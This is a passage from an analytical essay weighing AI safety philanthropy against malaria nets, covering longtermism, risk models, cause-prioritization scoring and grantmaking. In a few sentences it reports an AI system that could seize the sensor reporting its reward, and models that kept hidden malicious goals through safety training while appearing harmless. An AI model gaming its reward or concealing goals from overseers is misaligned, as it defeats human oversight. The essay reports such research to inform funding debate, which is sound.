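| 0.0001 point (invented) | 8,000 | $125,000 |

If $1 billion cuts the risk by more than about 0.0023 percentage point, a donor can favor AI safety over bed nets without longtermism. For smaller cuts, she has to count future people, though far fewer than Bostrom did. At a cut of 0.0001 point, AI safety matches nets once she counts about 174 billion future lives, or roughly seventeen centuries at ten billion lives a century. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figure is below that 0.0023-point threshold. Even if every catastrophe they have in mind killed everyone, the cost per living person saved would be more than twice that of nets.

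### People who may never exist

Many people deny the premise of additionality. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, so the absence of future generations is not in itself a loss. Bostrom accepted that his conclusion is weaker on this view. In 2003 he estimated that sudden extinction would take an average of 40 years from each of six billion people, a disaster comparable in scale to poverty and disease. He called reducing the risk "a very important but not completely dominating concern". In the example above, a donor with this view should use the cost per living person.

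Beckstead argues that person-affecting views face extreme difficulties. Greaves and MacAskill offer a reply that leaves those views mostly intact. They argue that in many AI scenarios a vast population exists either way, but its members may live well or under a permanent tyranny. Someone can care which happens without thinking it good to create extra people. In *What does the future ask of us?*, Mogensen considers a view on which adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse but adding a miserable person makes it worse. He thinks that, given a further assumption, even this view can support the claim that the long-run future is overwhelmingly important.

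The reply applies to entrenchment and to takeovers that leave many conscious beings alive, but not to simple extinction. Surveys of AI researchers often combine extinction and permanent disempowerment in a single question, so we can't tell from the results how much of the estimated risk the reply covers. Some strict person-affecting theorists would reject the reply entirely, because different people would be born in the good future and the bad one, so nobody would be better off in one than in the other. Greaves and MacAskill consider that position implausible. They point out that climate policy also changes who is born, yet few people conclude from this that governments may ignore the climate.

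### Cluelessness and tiny probabilities

Other critics accept that future people count but doubt that anyone knows how to help them. Greaves and MacAskill illustrate this worry by imagining longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to improve the distant future by spreading Christianity, perhaps by violence. Encouraging science would have done far more good, but they might never have thought of it. Greaves and MacAskill reply that people can only act on the probabilities they have, leaving some room for possibilities they haven't thought of. Random side effects, such as which children are born as a result of a grant, cancel out in expectation, but intended effects do so only if the work is as likely to backfire as to succeed, which they think is too pessimistic about AI safety.

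Backfiring is a more serious possibility than this suggests. Ord himself thinks research on deflecting asteroids is a bad idea, because people are more likely to use the technology to steer an asteroid towards the Earth than away from it. Methods that make an AI system reliably obey its owner lower the risk of an AI takeover, but they would also give a dictator a more dependable police force. Whether such research helps on balance depends on which danger is greater, and there are no data to settle that. Greaves and MacAskill believe that any reasonable set of probabilities favours AI safety over bed nets, but they admit that this is contentious.

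Risk neutrality has strange results when probabilities are very small. Suppose someone can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many people in expectation, but choosing it almost certainly means saving no one and letting the thousand die. Philosophers call a decision theory "fanatical" if it always favours such gambles when the prize is large enough.

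Avoiding fanaticism also creates problems. Greaves and MacAskill cite a proof by Beckstead and Teruji Thomas that starts with a sure benefit and moves through a series of gambles, each slightly less likely to pay off than the last but with a much larger prize. Anyone who prefers the sure benefit to the final, very unlikely prize must at some point refuse to accept a slightly lower chance of winning, however much larger the prize becomes. In his dissertation, Beckstead offers no solution. He recommends continuing to use principles he knows are inconsistent, but using them "tastefully".

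The objection is weaker against governments than against individual donors. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that spending $1 billion has one chance in 100,000 of averting an AI catastrophe. People routinely take precautions against smaller risks, such as wearing a helmet to cycle 35 miles, when the chance of dying is about one in a million. At the same rate, a $10,000 donation has one chance in ten billion of averting the catastrophe, and people base few everyday decisions on odds that small. Barrett and Schmidt likewise argue in *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (2022) that the standard case for longtermism is more robust for institutions than for individual action.

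### Thorstad's argument from ongoing risk

The philosopher David Thorstad grants total utilitarianism and expected value and still rejects the conclusion. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he argues, counterintuitively, that reducing a risk is usually less valuable when the risk is high, because if humanity survives this century, it will face the same danger in the next.

In his simplest model, every century of human life has the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. With a risk of 20 percent per century, the future is worth four centuries of life, compared with 999 at a risk of 0.1 percent. Eliminating this century's risk while leaving later risks unchanged is worth one extra century, whatever the level of risk. An absolute cut in this century's risk is worth the size of the cut multiplied by *v*/*r*, so the same cut is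 worth 100 times as much at a risk of 0.2 percent per century as at 20 percent.

The model changes the invented example a great deal. If $1 billion cuts the risk by 0.0001 percentage points, and each century contains ten billion lives, then a constant risk of 20 percent per century makes the cost $20,000 per life, and nets are still cheaper. At 0.2 percent, the cost falls to $200. The break-even level is about 5.5 percent per century. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad on the movement's forum, starts from the economist Nicholas Stern's figure of 0.1 percent a year, or nearly 10 percent per century, and cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's view that Stern exaggerated at least tenfold. Nets are the cheaper way to save a life on Stern's figure, but not on Ng's. However, someone who puts the risk from AI at 10 percent this century cannot simply adopt Ng's figure.

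Such a pessimist has to believe that the danger is temporary. Ord, following the astronomer Carl Sagan, holds that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", after which the risk will drop. *High risk, low reward* calculates the value of reducing risk under this assumption. If the risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and 0.01 percent per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries of life. The same cut is worth three centuries of life if the peril lasts for twenty centuries, and a tenth of a century if it lasts for fifty.

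Thorstad doubts that the danger will end so soon or fall so far. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but they don't explain how wisdom would reduce risk many times over. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, richer societies spend more on safety until the risk nearly disappears. Thorstad objects that consumption drives the risk in that model, whereas new technology drives the risks from AI and engineered diseases. He adds that countries tend to spend too little on safety when the whole world benefits. He sets aside the possibility that AI itself ends the time of perils, for instance by putting civilization under a single entity that can manage every other risk. Many people who worry about AI expect something like this, so his argument is incomplete for AI. It does show that a high estimate of AI risk supports astronomical stakes only if combined with an optimistic forecast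 of what comes afterwards. In a later paper, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2024) argues that three common errors of calculation also inflate the value of reducing existential risk.

### Doubts about the AI estimates

All of these calculations are based on the assumptions that AI is a large risk and that money can reduce it. In a survey of 352 leading AI researchers published in 2018, the median estimate of existential risk from human-level AI was 5 percent, and a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers found the same median for extinction or permanent disempowerment. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put the risk above 10 percent by 2070. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative figures they use, and note that respondents to an earlier survey gave implausibly different answers when the wording changed slightly. People who choose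 to work on existential risk are also likely to give high estimates of it.

Greaves and MacAskill allow for error by putting the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 percent, a fiftieth of the survey median. But no survey supports their assumption that $1 billion would prevent 1 percent of such catastrophes. If it prevented only 0.01 percent, saving a person alive today would cost $1.25 million. AI safety would still be 40 times as cost-effective as bed nets if 10¹⁴ future people were counted. Counting future people therefore lets the case survive large errors about what the money achieves. This is a strength if the argument is sound, but it gives doubters a reason for suspicion.

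Some of Greaves and MacAskill's evidence is also dated. Effective altruists favor causes that are large in scale, tractable and neglected, and AI safety was extremely neglected in 2020. Open Philanthropy was then the only major foundation with AI risk as a key focus, and it spent under $30 million a year on it. Greaves and MacAskill expect donors to fund the best projects first, so any growth in spending since then means the next billion dollars would achieve less.

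### The case from people alive today

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter. They use Ord's estimates to calculate that the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster within a decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They propose a package of measures against all three dangers that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They claim the package would cut the risk of a global catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least five billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage point.

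That cut would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. US agencies value safety rules by estimating what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. Even at $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years. About four-fifths of the benefit goes to Americans already alive. The package therefore passes the government's own test without relying on longtermism.

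The weak point is the 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk, which Shulman and Thornley defend as a low bar but do not derive from the measures themselves. Their figures imply a risk of about 1.85 percent over the decade, so the package would have to remove around a twentieth of that risk. If the risk were ten times lower, the package would have to remove more than half of it.

Passing the government's test also does not show that a donor should prefer the package to nets. Counting lives saved worldwide, the package costs up to $80,000 per life, or $16,000 if it cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage point, as Shulman and Thornley think more likely. Spending on AI might save lives at a lower cost than the package as a whole. They allot up to $10 billion to AI safety and governance, about 3 percent of the costs they itemize. That spending would match nets if it cut the risk by 0.036 percentage point,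 a little over a third of the minimum they claim for the whole package.

The case based on the interests of living people should appeal to anyone who gives little weight to people who may never exist. Shulman and Thornley recommend that longtermists use it too when they deal with governments. They think the longtermist argument is unsuitable for a democracy because it could justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilization. Voters would reject any government that tried this. By their estimate, ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as longtermist policy would. Longtermists could still persuade the public to pay for extras, such as modest refuges. *The Long-Term Future*, a profile on the movement's main website, suggests the cause to individual donors who expect serious existential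 threats within a century and can accept uncertainty about whether they are having an effect.

Counting only living people can also change how quickly one wants AI to be developed. Bostrom points out that people now alive will benefit from advanced technology only if it arrives before they die. A total utilitarian should accept almost any delay that makes the future safer, but someone who cares only about the living has to weigh the risk of catastrophe against deaths from age and disease during the delay. If a ten-year pause in AI development cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage point, it would save eight million of the people now alive in expectation. On this view, the pause would still be a mistake if it held up medical advances that would have saved more.

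## How causes are compared, and what counts as evidence

Nobody has measured what $1 billion of AI safety work achieves, so Greaves and MacAskill had to assume a figure. Effective altruists lack such data for most of the problems they consider, so they usually try to estimate three other quantities and multiply them instead. Coefficient Giving devised the method, according to 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, which sets out a more exact version.

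### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Scale, or importance, is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the share of the problem that a given proportional increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the proportional increase that one extra dollar brings about, so it is high when few resources go to the problem. *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework*, an essay on the movement's forum, shows how they combine:

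(good done / share of problem solved) × (share solved / proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase / extra dollar) = good done / extra dollar

The middle terms cancel. Suppose a disease destroys a million years of healthy life annually, the world spends $100 million a year on it, and doubling the spending would prevent a tenth of that loss.

| Factor | Value in the invented case |
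|---|---|
| Scale | 10,000 healthy years for each percentage point of the disease removed |
| Tractability | 0.1 point removed for each 1 percent increase in spending |
| Neglectedness | A 1 percent increase for each extra $1 million |
| Product | 1,000 healthy years per $1 million, or $1,000 per healthy year |

Because the terms cancel, the formula is true by definition and cannot be evidence for any ranking. It is useful only if the three factors are easier to estimate than the answer. Scale and neglectedness often are, since one can count the sick and add up budgets, but tractability is harder. Anyone who knows that doubling the budget would remove a tenth of the disease could divide that effect by the cost without using the formula. 80,000 Hours accepts that direct comparison is sensible where such data exist, and offers the three factors for fields like political advocacy and original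 research, where they mostly don't. The method is most needed in these fields, but the lack of data also leaves tractability closest to a guess.

Neglectedness matters because returns diminish as people use up the best opportunities. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of resources solves about the same additional share of the problem. If progress equals *k* ln *R*, where *R* is total resources and *k* reflects how easy the problem is, the next dollar adds *k*/*R*. A tenfold rise in spending therefore cuts the value of the next dollar to a tenth, unless the problem has become larger or easier. In the invented case, a healthy year would cost $10,000 once spending reached $1 billion.

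A problem can also be neglected for a good reason. Ageing contributes to almost two-thirds of the world's ill health, and only a few institutes study how to prevent its causes, but many scientists avoid the field because they think the problem is too hard.

To compare problems, 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two more points mean ten times as much, and adds up the scores. Its staff feel reasonably confident in a ranking when one problem leads by four points, or 100 times, and treat a lead of three or fewer as a close call. Some of the scores imply that working on one problem is 10,000 times as effective as working on another. 80,000 Hours doesn't believe this, partly because a very high score may be a mistake.

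### Open Philanthropy's case in 2016

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (May 2016), Karnofsky used the three criteria to explain why Open Philanthropy was making AI a priority. He considered AI important because of the prospect of "transformative AI", which he roughly defined in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) as AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He put the chance of this within 20 years at 10 percent or more. He expected the results to be good on the whole, but worried that authoritarians or terrorists might misuse the technology, and that a powerful system might pursue a badly specified goal. He did not think a catastrophic accident was very likely, but he thought the stakes were high enough that a small probability still mattered.

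On neglectedness, he found a few organizations working to reduce the risks, most of them connected to effective altruism and with little overlap with mainstream AI research. Tractability had long been his biggest reservation, because transformative AI might be more than a century away and work on such a distant technology could easily be futile. He changed his mind partly because a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years made it more likely that current methods would still be relevant, and partly because researchers had described problems they could start on. One was how to stop a system that learns by maximizing a reward signal from taking control of the sensor that reports the reward and fixing it at the maximum. Tests might not reveal the danger, because the system might find this strategy only once it had wide access to the real world.

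Karnofsky added that the money could be useful even if the research was not, because more technically trained people would be thinking about the risks. This is a reasonable argument for building a field, but it makes the case for funding hard to test, since growth in the field counts as progress whether or not the research produces results.

He also sought out critics. Open Philanthropy requested 35 conversations with AI researchers and had 25. It met fewer strong sceptics than expected, but a few prominent researchers who were probably sceptical declined to talk, so the sample leaned towards agreement. Karnofsky listed the danger of an "echo chamber" among his reservations. He also thought government regulation of AI would probably be unhelpful at that point, and feared that publicity about the risks would lead to it too early.

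### Whether AI risk is still neglected

80,000 Hours estimated in an older profile, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, that about 300 people were working on the worst risks from AI and that spending on those risks was about $50 million in 2020. Its replacement, *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, cites a 2025 count of 1,100 people. That count includes only organizations that describe their work as AI safety, and 80,000 Hours thinks the true number is a few thousand.

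If returns are logarithmic, the field's growth from 300 people to 1,100 cuts the value of one more person to about a quarter of what it was, and growth to 3,000 cuts it to a tenth. The loss would be smaller if the problem has become larger or easier, and both are plausible. AI systems are far more capable than in 2022, and researchers can now run experiments on systems that deceive their users, instead of having to reason about hypothetical ones. Nobody seems to have estimated whether these changes offset a tenfold drop. A factor of ten is worth two points on 80,000 Hours' scale, so the field's growth alone would not overturn a four-point lead, but it would make the comparison close.

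80,000 Hours still calls AI risk severely neglected. Its article *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* supports this by comparing the field's headcount with those of the Nature Conservancy, which alone has 3,000 to 4,000 employees, and the World Health Organization, which has over 8,000. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a headcount shows how much one more person would add in proportion to the existing effort, but that person's value also depends on how much of the problem the extra effort would solve.

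The answer also depends on who is counted as working on the problem. In *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, 80,000 Hours estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and that the number working on many other AI risks is in the tens. It warns that narrowly defined problems tend to score better, and that someone with a motive could make a problem look more pressing by redefining it. An analyst who counts only a few dozen specialists must also count only the harm their specialty could prevent. AI companies' ordinary work on making products obey their customers further complicates the count. 80,000 Hours generally leaves such indirect effort out of neglectedness and gives the problem a lower tractability score to compensate. Without the lower tractability score, the cause would look better than it is.

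AI safety may soon have a greater shortage of people than of money. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and some of it will probably go to AI safety. If spending reached $1 billion a year, the neglectedness score would be 4, down from about 6.6 at the 2020 level of spending. A donor in 2026 therefore has less reason than Karnofsky had to assume that AI risk as a whole is short of funds. The argument that AI risk is neglected is more convincing when applied to particular problems within the field.

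### From trials to arguments

Evaluators can judge malaria charities by randomized trials, in which researchers choose at random which villages get nets, then compare deaths in villages with and without them. Such trials can reveal differences that intuition would miss. In the data on health treatments that led to the founding of 80,000 Hours, the best treatments were about 60 times as cost-effective as the median. The original analysis overstated the top result, but the best treatments still ranked highest after correction.

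No one can run a controlled trial of AI safety research's effect on the world's future, so the case for AI risk rests on other kinds of evidence, each with its own weakness. Arguments about how a goal-directed system would behave can be logically valid but start from false assumptions about the systems that companies will build. Surveys collect the opinions of people who know the technology, but knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects on civilization. 80,000 Hours cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a forecasting project, in which the median estimate of the probability of extinction or a comparable disaster was again at least 5 percent.

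Forecasting tournaments bring in people with a record of accurate predictions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts on average put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while "superforecasters", who had done unusually well on earlier questions, put it at 0.38 percent. Those earlier questions were about events that could be checked within months or years, and it is uncertain how far the superforecasters' skill extends to unprecedented events decades away.

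Experiments have become a larger part of the case. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who wrote the current profile with Cody Fenwick, describes the 2022 version as mostly theoretical and says the new one draws on recent empirical evidence. For example, 80,000 Hours reports that when Anthropic researchers gave models simple malicious goals and then put them through safety training, the models appeared harmless but kept their goals. This shows that such training can fail to remove a hidden goal, but not how often models acquire one without being given it.

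The experts' and superforecasters' estimates differ by a factor of about eight, or 1.8 points on 80,000 Hours' scale. Tractability is far less certain. Someone who thinks doubling the effort would solve 10 percent of the problem rates its tractability six points higher than someone who expects 0.01 percent, a thousandfold difference. In the same Grace survey, most respondents thought alignment was harder than other problems in AI. The ranking of AI against other causes may depend more on what the work can achieve than on the probability of catastrophe, which is the subject of much of the public argument.

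### How effective altruists use evidence in three fields

Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, examined how effective altruists justify their funding in neglected tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety. They combined three studies begun separately, with 177 interviews in all, and did 40 more interviews for the comparison. They also analysed documents and, for the cultured meat study, observed the people developing it.

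In tropical disease, effective altruists mostly paid to distribute treatments that already worked, such as deworming pills, and seldom helped scientists develop new ones. Even with proven treatments, they made contestable choices about what to measure. Health campaigners had used the label "neglected" to distinguish diseases such as leprosy and dengue fever from HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which attracted more money. An analysis that Giving What We Can used combined the two groups, on the grounds that malaria was underfunded too. In 2012 Giving What We Can also lowered its estimate for deworming because of errors in the underlying figures.

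Cultured meat is grown from animal cells, and its supporters hope it will replace factory farming. There were no sales to measure when effective altruists began to back it. Animal Charity Evaluators, which rates animal charities, gave its "Standout Charity" label to New Harvest, a group that supports the research, but called its own estimate of the group's cost-effectiveness too speculative. Another charity predicted competitive products in about a decade, but the evaluators thought 10 to 70 years was more realistic. Some scientists and founders in the field complained that effective altruists lacked expertise and humility, though one acknowledged that they had brought in a lot of money.

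In AI safety, funders tried to build the expertise they would normally have consulted. In 2011 Karnofsky declined to recommend a grant to the organization now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He shared many of its views, but declined partly because few of the people who should have been able to judge it endorsed it. By 2016 he had concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the question than Bostrom or the institute's staff. He had earlier held the lack of expert support against the cause, but now took it as a sign of neglect. Both judgments can be reasonable, but a funder who moves from the first to the second loses an outside check on its decisions.

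Taillandier and colleagues call this measuring and ranking "philanthropic metric work". They argue that the apparently strict criteria leave plenty of room for intuition and personal values, and that effective altruists know it. One interviewee, who gave mostly to malaria and deworming charities, said that large expected values were "kind of like magic numbers". Another thought people had tired of the rigour that trials demand. Taillandier and colleagues therefore see a continuing struggle between people who prefer safe bets and people who prefer risky ones with larger possible rewards, and they reject the common account that a movement devoted to evidence drifted into speculation.

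The interviews are good evidence of how people justify their choices, but they can't establish which choices were right. Most of the original AI interviews also date from 2016 to 2021, before the recent experiments. All three fields involve judgment, but their estimates are not equally easy to check. The deworming error was discovered because other researchers could check the figures, while no comparable check exists for the chance of an AI catastrophe.

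### Hits-based giving and worldview diversification

Open Philanthropy responded to weak evidence with hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that will probably fail, since a few large successes may justify the total cost. It published an essay with that title in April 2016, a month before it published its case for AI. Suppose a funder considers twenty grants of $1 million, each with a 5 percent chance of producing $100 million in benefits. A funder who required proof that each grant would work would make none of them, even though the expected benefit is $100 million for $20 million spent. The chance that every grant fails is 36 percent.

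This calculation assumes that the grants succeed or fail independently. Twenty grants on AI risk share a premise, and if very capable AI turns out to be easy to control, most of them will have been unnecessary. An investor in start-ups learns which bets succeeded, but a hit in AI safety might be a disaster that never happens, so a funder must judge by intermediate results, such as whether good researchers have joined the field. Karnofsky acknowledged in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence* (2016) that hits-based philanthropy depends on many judgment calls, and said that Open Philanthropy had deliberately given major weight to the views of individual leaders and program officers.

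Worldview diversification means dividing a budget among different moral and empirical outlooks, then trying to do the most good by the standards of each. People with one outlook might count only people alive today and trust only well-tested programs, while others might give great weight to animals' suffering or include future people. Taillandier and colleagues cite Open Philanthropy's commitment to the idea, which Karnofsky set out in 2016, as a sign that the movement openly accepts its disagreements.

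Without such a division, the worldview with the largest stakes tends to get all the money. Suppose a funder gives a 10 percent chance to a worldview on which AI work does 1,000 times as much good per dollar as malaria nets, and a 90 percent chance to one on which it does nothing. In expectation, AI work is 100 times as good, so nets get no money until returns to AI work have fallen a hundredfold. Worldview diversification keeps some money for nets, so the funder still does some good if the reasoning about AI is mistaken. In its career advice, 80,000 Hours similarly says that one person can focus on only one or two problems, but a large group should probably spread out over several.

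The shares of the budget are hard to set because calculating them would require a common measure for the outlooks, and the funder divided the budget because it lacked one. Judged by any single outlook, most of the money also looks badly spent. Diversification explains how a funder can consistently support both bed nets and AI research, but it doesn't show that the AI share is the right size or that the AI grants achieve anything.

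### False precision

Critics object that putting numbers on such guesses makes them look like measurements, and the arithmetic supports this objection. If each of the three scores could easily be off by two points in either direction, and the errors are independent, then the total is uncertain by about 3.5 points and the gap between two such problems by about 4.9. These figures come from the usual rule for combining errors, which takes the square root of the sum of their squares. A four-point lead, which gives 80,000 Hours' staff reasonable confidence, would then be within the margin of error. The problem at the top of a long list is also probably there partly because its score is too high.

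80,000 Hours concedes much of this. It advises readers to take the summed scores with "a lot of salt", warns that an incomplete model can mislead more than common sense, and considers other evidence before ranking a problem. But it argues that problems often differ so much that even inaccurate measurements may be a better guide than intuition.

Effective altruists can add that refusing to compare is also a choice. A foundation that declines to weigh malaria against AI still has to divide its budget between them, and the split implies some view of their relative value, even if nobody has written it down. Writing down the numbers lets other people find mistakes in them. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks comparison can be avoided, but it doesn't show that a score is more accurate than an experienced person's judgment. One sensible way to test a conclusion is to change the doubtful inputs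 and see if it still holds. The conclusion that malaria nets are a better use of money than Medicaid passes this test, but the conclusion that AI safety is a better use than nets passes only if one counts a large number of future people.

### The 2026 debate about the early worriers

Effective altruists who worried about AI in the mid-2010s relied almost entirely on argument, and in 2026 members of the EA Forum discussed whether events had proved them right. A former Vox journalist, now at Coefficient Giving, started the discussion. After attending an effective altruism conference in 2015 where AI risk dominated the conversation, he had written that speculation about a technology that didn't exist might distract effective altruists from poor people and animals. He now thought it extremely obvious that he had been wrong. He had assumed that mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers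 would be preparing for the danger if it were serious, but they turned out to be poor forecasters.

He thought the people who worried early about AI were right that it might improve quickly and matter enormously. They disagreed with one another about the dangers, and he didn't say that any particular estimate had been correct. His main lesson was to trust their predictions much more in future.

A sceptic replied that being right about AI's progress was different from having done anything useful about it. He admitted that he too had been wrong to dismiss AI, but he couldn't point to a breakthrough by the safety organizations and suspected that companies would have done much of the same research to make their products reliable. Others pointed to the institutes, outside testing groups and training programs that the movement had helped to build. One participant suggested, more harshly, that early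 concern about AI may have drawn people into building it and started the race sooner.

The forecasts of rapid AI progress have held up well, which should raise anyone's estimate of the scale of the problem. Their accuracy is weaker evidence that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, which people who agree about its capabilities still dispute. It is hardly evidence about tractability, because people can predict a problem without knowing how to solve it.

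Most of a malaria net's value lies in the decades that a rescued child goes on to live, so nets would look much worse, as one commenter argued, if AI were nearly certain to kill everyone in a few years. A 10 percent chance of that would reduce their value by at most about 10 percent, which is much less than the other uncertainties in the comparison. People who worried about AI early also had the advantage of joining the field when almost nobody else had. Someone persuaded by their record in 2026 enters a field that may have ten times as many people as in 2022, so the early entrants' success is a poor guide to what the same bet is worth now.

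## How grantmakers decide and what they have funded in AI

When Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, began funding AI safety in 2015, very few philanthropists were thinking seriously about the subject. In 2025 it directed more than $1 billion across all its causes, over 50 percent more than in 2024, according to chief executive Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Most of the money still comes from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, but other donors supplied over $200 million of the 2025 total, more than double what they gave in 2024.

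The AI fund has made more than 570 grants. Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* lists four kinds of work the fund supports: technical safety research, governance and policy, "capacity building" (training people and helping them enter the field), and new projects that would matter most if transformative AI arrives soon. The grants vary widely in size. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists grants of $18,548 to SecureBio for a dashboard of AI's biological capabilities, $240,597 to the Institute for Security and Technology for work on chip export controls, and $500,000 to Speculative Technologies for leadership training.

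### How Coefficient Giving chooses

*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruiting post by a member of the AI staff, describes where grants come from. Some begin as proposals, often in answer to a published call, and the grantmaker who investigates them may suggest changes. Some renew support for an existing grantee, with more money for the best performers. Others begin when staff notice that something is missing, such as a credible scorecard of AI companies, and look for a founder to build it. This last approach takes far more staff time per dollar, but the AI teams have moved towards it because they expect powerful AI sooner than they used to. They closed one open call to free up time for this work.

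The grantmaker makes the case for a grant, and once it is approved, Coefficient Giving recommends it to the donor, usually Good Ventures. The organization tries to equalize marginal returns, so that the last dollar in each fund does about as much good as the last dollar in any other. A worthwhile project can therefore still fall below the bar. Berger admits that ranking existing proposals this way would have missed many of the best grants, which were far above the bar but required staff to first recruit a founder or more or less create the organization.

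An open call is an easier route to funding. *Capacity-building grants for AI risk* invites individuals as well as organizations, accepts part-time projects, and promises most decisions within three months. According to the recruiting post, a new grantmaker on the AI teams would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. Few jobs in philanthropy give a newcomer so much discretion, and some people have come to this one straight from university.

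### The 2025 technical call and one grant

Berger concedes that the technical safety team had started slowly. In early 2025 the team concluded that AI systems had become capable enough for useful experiments, and that the field now lacked money and people more than research ideas. It opened a $40 million call for proposals on several priority research directions and changed its approval process to decide faster. Technical funding rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants.

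Berger says the call helped produce this increase, but doesn't say how much. The planned $40 million would cover only a little over a third of the extra $111 million, so either the team spent far more on the call than planned, or most of the growth came from renewals and projects outside it.

One of the largest technical grants of that year went to FAR.AI, a nonprofit that works on making advanced AI systems trustworthy. The grant was for $28,675,000 over three years, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*, a machine-made copy of the funder's database entry. Its stated purpose was to expand the technical research team, start an internship and fellowship program, and pay for a governance team. The copied figure needs confirmation, but it is consistent with *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), in which FAR.AI reported over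 $30 million in commitments for 2025 and said they would allow it to expand its research and field-building significantly.

The reported result, about four months after the grant, was a larger organization. That is an intermediate result, and it would be unfair to expect safer AI systems so soon. The announcement also makes the funding look more widely shared than it was. If the copied figure is right, this one grant made up as much as 95 percent of the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which FAR.AI also lists as a principal supporter, recommended $919,000, of which $719,000 depended on matching donations from others.

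In an older example, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 in 2019 to a student side project that became MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 scholars, and reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. This is an impressive return on a small grant, although MATS accepts only 4 to 7 percent of applicants, and some applicants that strong would have entered the field anyway. Berger also chose the example because it had succeeded. A fair test of hits-based giving would include all the small grants from those years, even those that achieved nothing.

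### How much has gone to AI

Published totals for Coefficient Giving's AI grants differ, mainly because they cover different years and different kinds of work.

| Year | Technical research | Governance, training and other | All AI grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | – | Under $30 million |
| 2024 | $46 million | – | – |
| 2025 | $157 million | About $240 million (by subtraction) | About $400 million |
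| 2026, as expected in May | – | – | About $1 billion |

Greaves and MacAskill gave the 2020 figure, and Berger gave the technical totals. The $400 million comes from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest for funders and grant seekers in the field. Its compiler added up the public grants of two Coefficient Giving funds, one for AI and one for catastrophic risks in general. The sum may therefore include some grants that have little to do with AI, and it omits unpublished grants.

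The public lists probably omit many technical grants. The compiler counted 226 public grants in 2025, while Berger counts more than 200 in technical safety alone. If both counts covered the same grants, the other 25 or so would have totaled $240 million, or nearly $10 million each, which is hard to believe. The true total for AI may therefore be well over $400 million.

Dividing the $240 million between governance and training would be guesswork, because the funds' names don't correspond to types of work. A course that teaches engineers the skills for alignment research received £845,790 from the capacity-building budget in January 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)*. The technical grant to FAR.AI also paid for fellowships and a governance team. Multi-year grants distort annual totals too. If Coefficient Giving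 counted the whole FAR.AI grant in 2025, the grant made up 18 percent of that year's technical total, although FAR.AI will spend it over three years.

Longterm Wiki gives a much lower figure for Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants since 2014: $336 million, or 12 percent of all the funder's grants. That implies total giving of $2.8 billion, but the funder's total had passed $5 billion by the end of 2025, so the figure is probably years out of date.

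The 2026 figure is an intention, and in March Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year because staff might prioritize building organizations that could absorb more money later. By May, the expected amount for AI was about $1 billion from Good Ventures alone, according to the recruiting post. That would roughly match the year's commitment to the global health charities GiveWell recommends.

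### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's procedure

Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), employs no permanent team of program officers to choose his grants. He borrows the judgment of people who mostly do other work, and software combines their opinions. SFF calls the method the S-process, short for "simulation process". It works as follows:

1. An applicant fills in a form that also requests a speculation grant, an early payment that certain people can make on their own judgment from a set budget. Only applicants who get one are sure of consideration. According to the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, over 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one.
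2. Recommenders study the applications. For each project they enter a curve that represents how much good the next dollar would do, given what the project has already received. They discuss the projects and revise their curves.
3. Tallinn enters similar curves for the recommenders, which represent how much he values letting each of them direct the next dollar.
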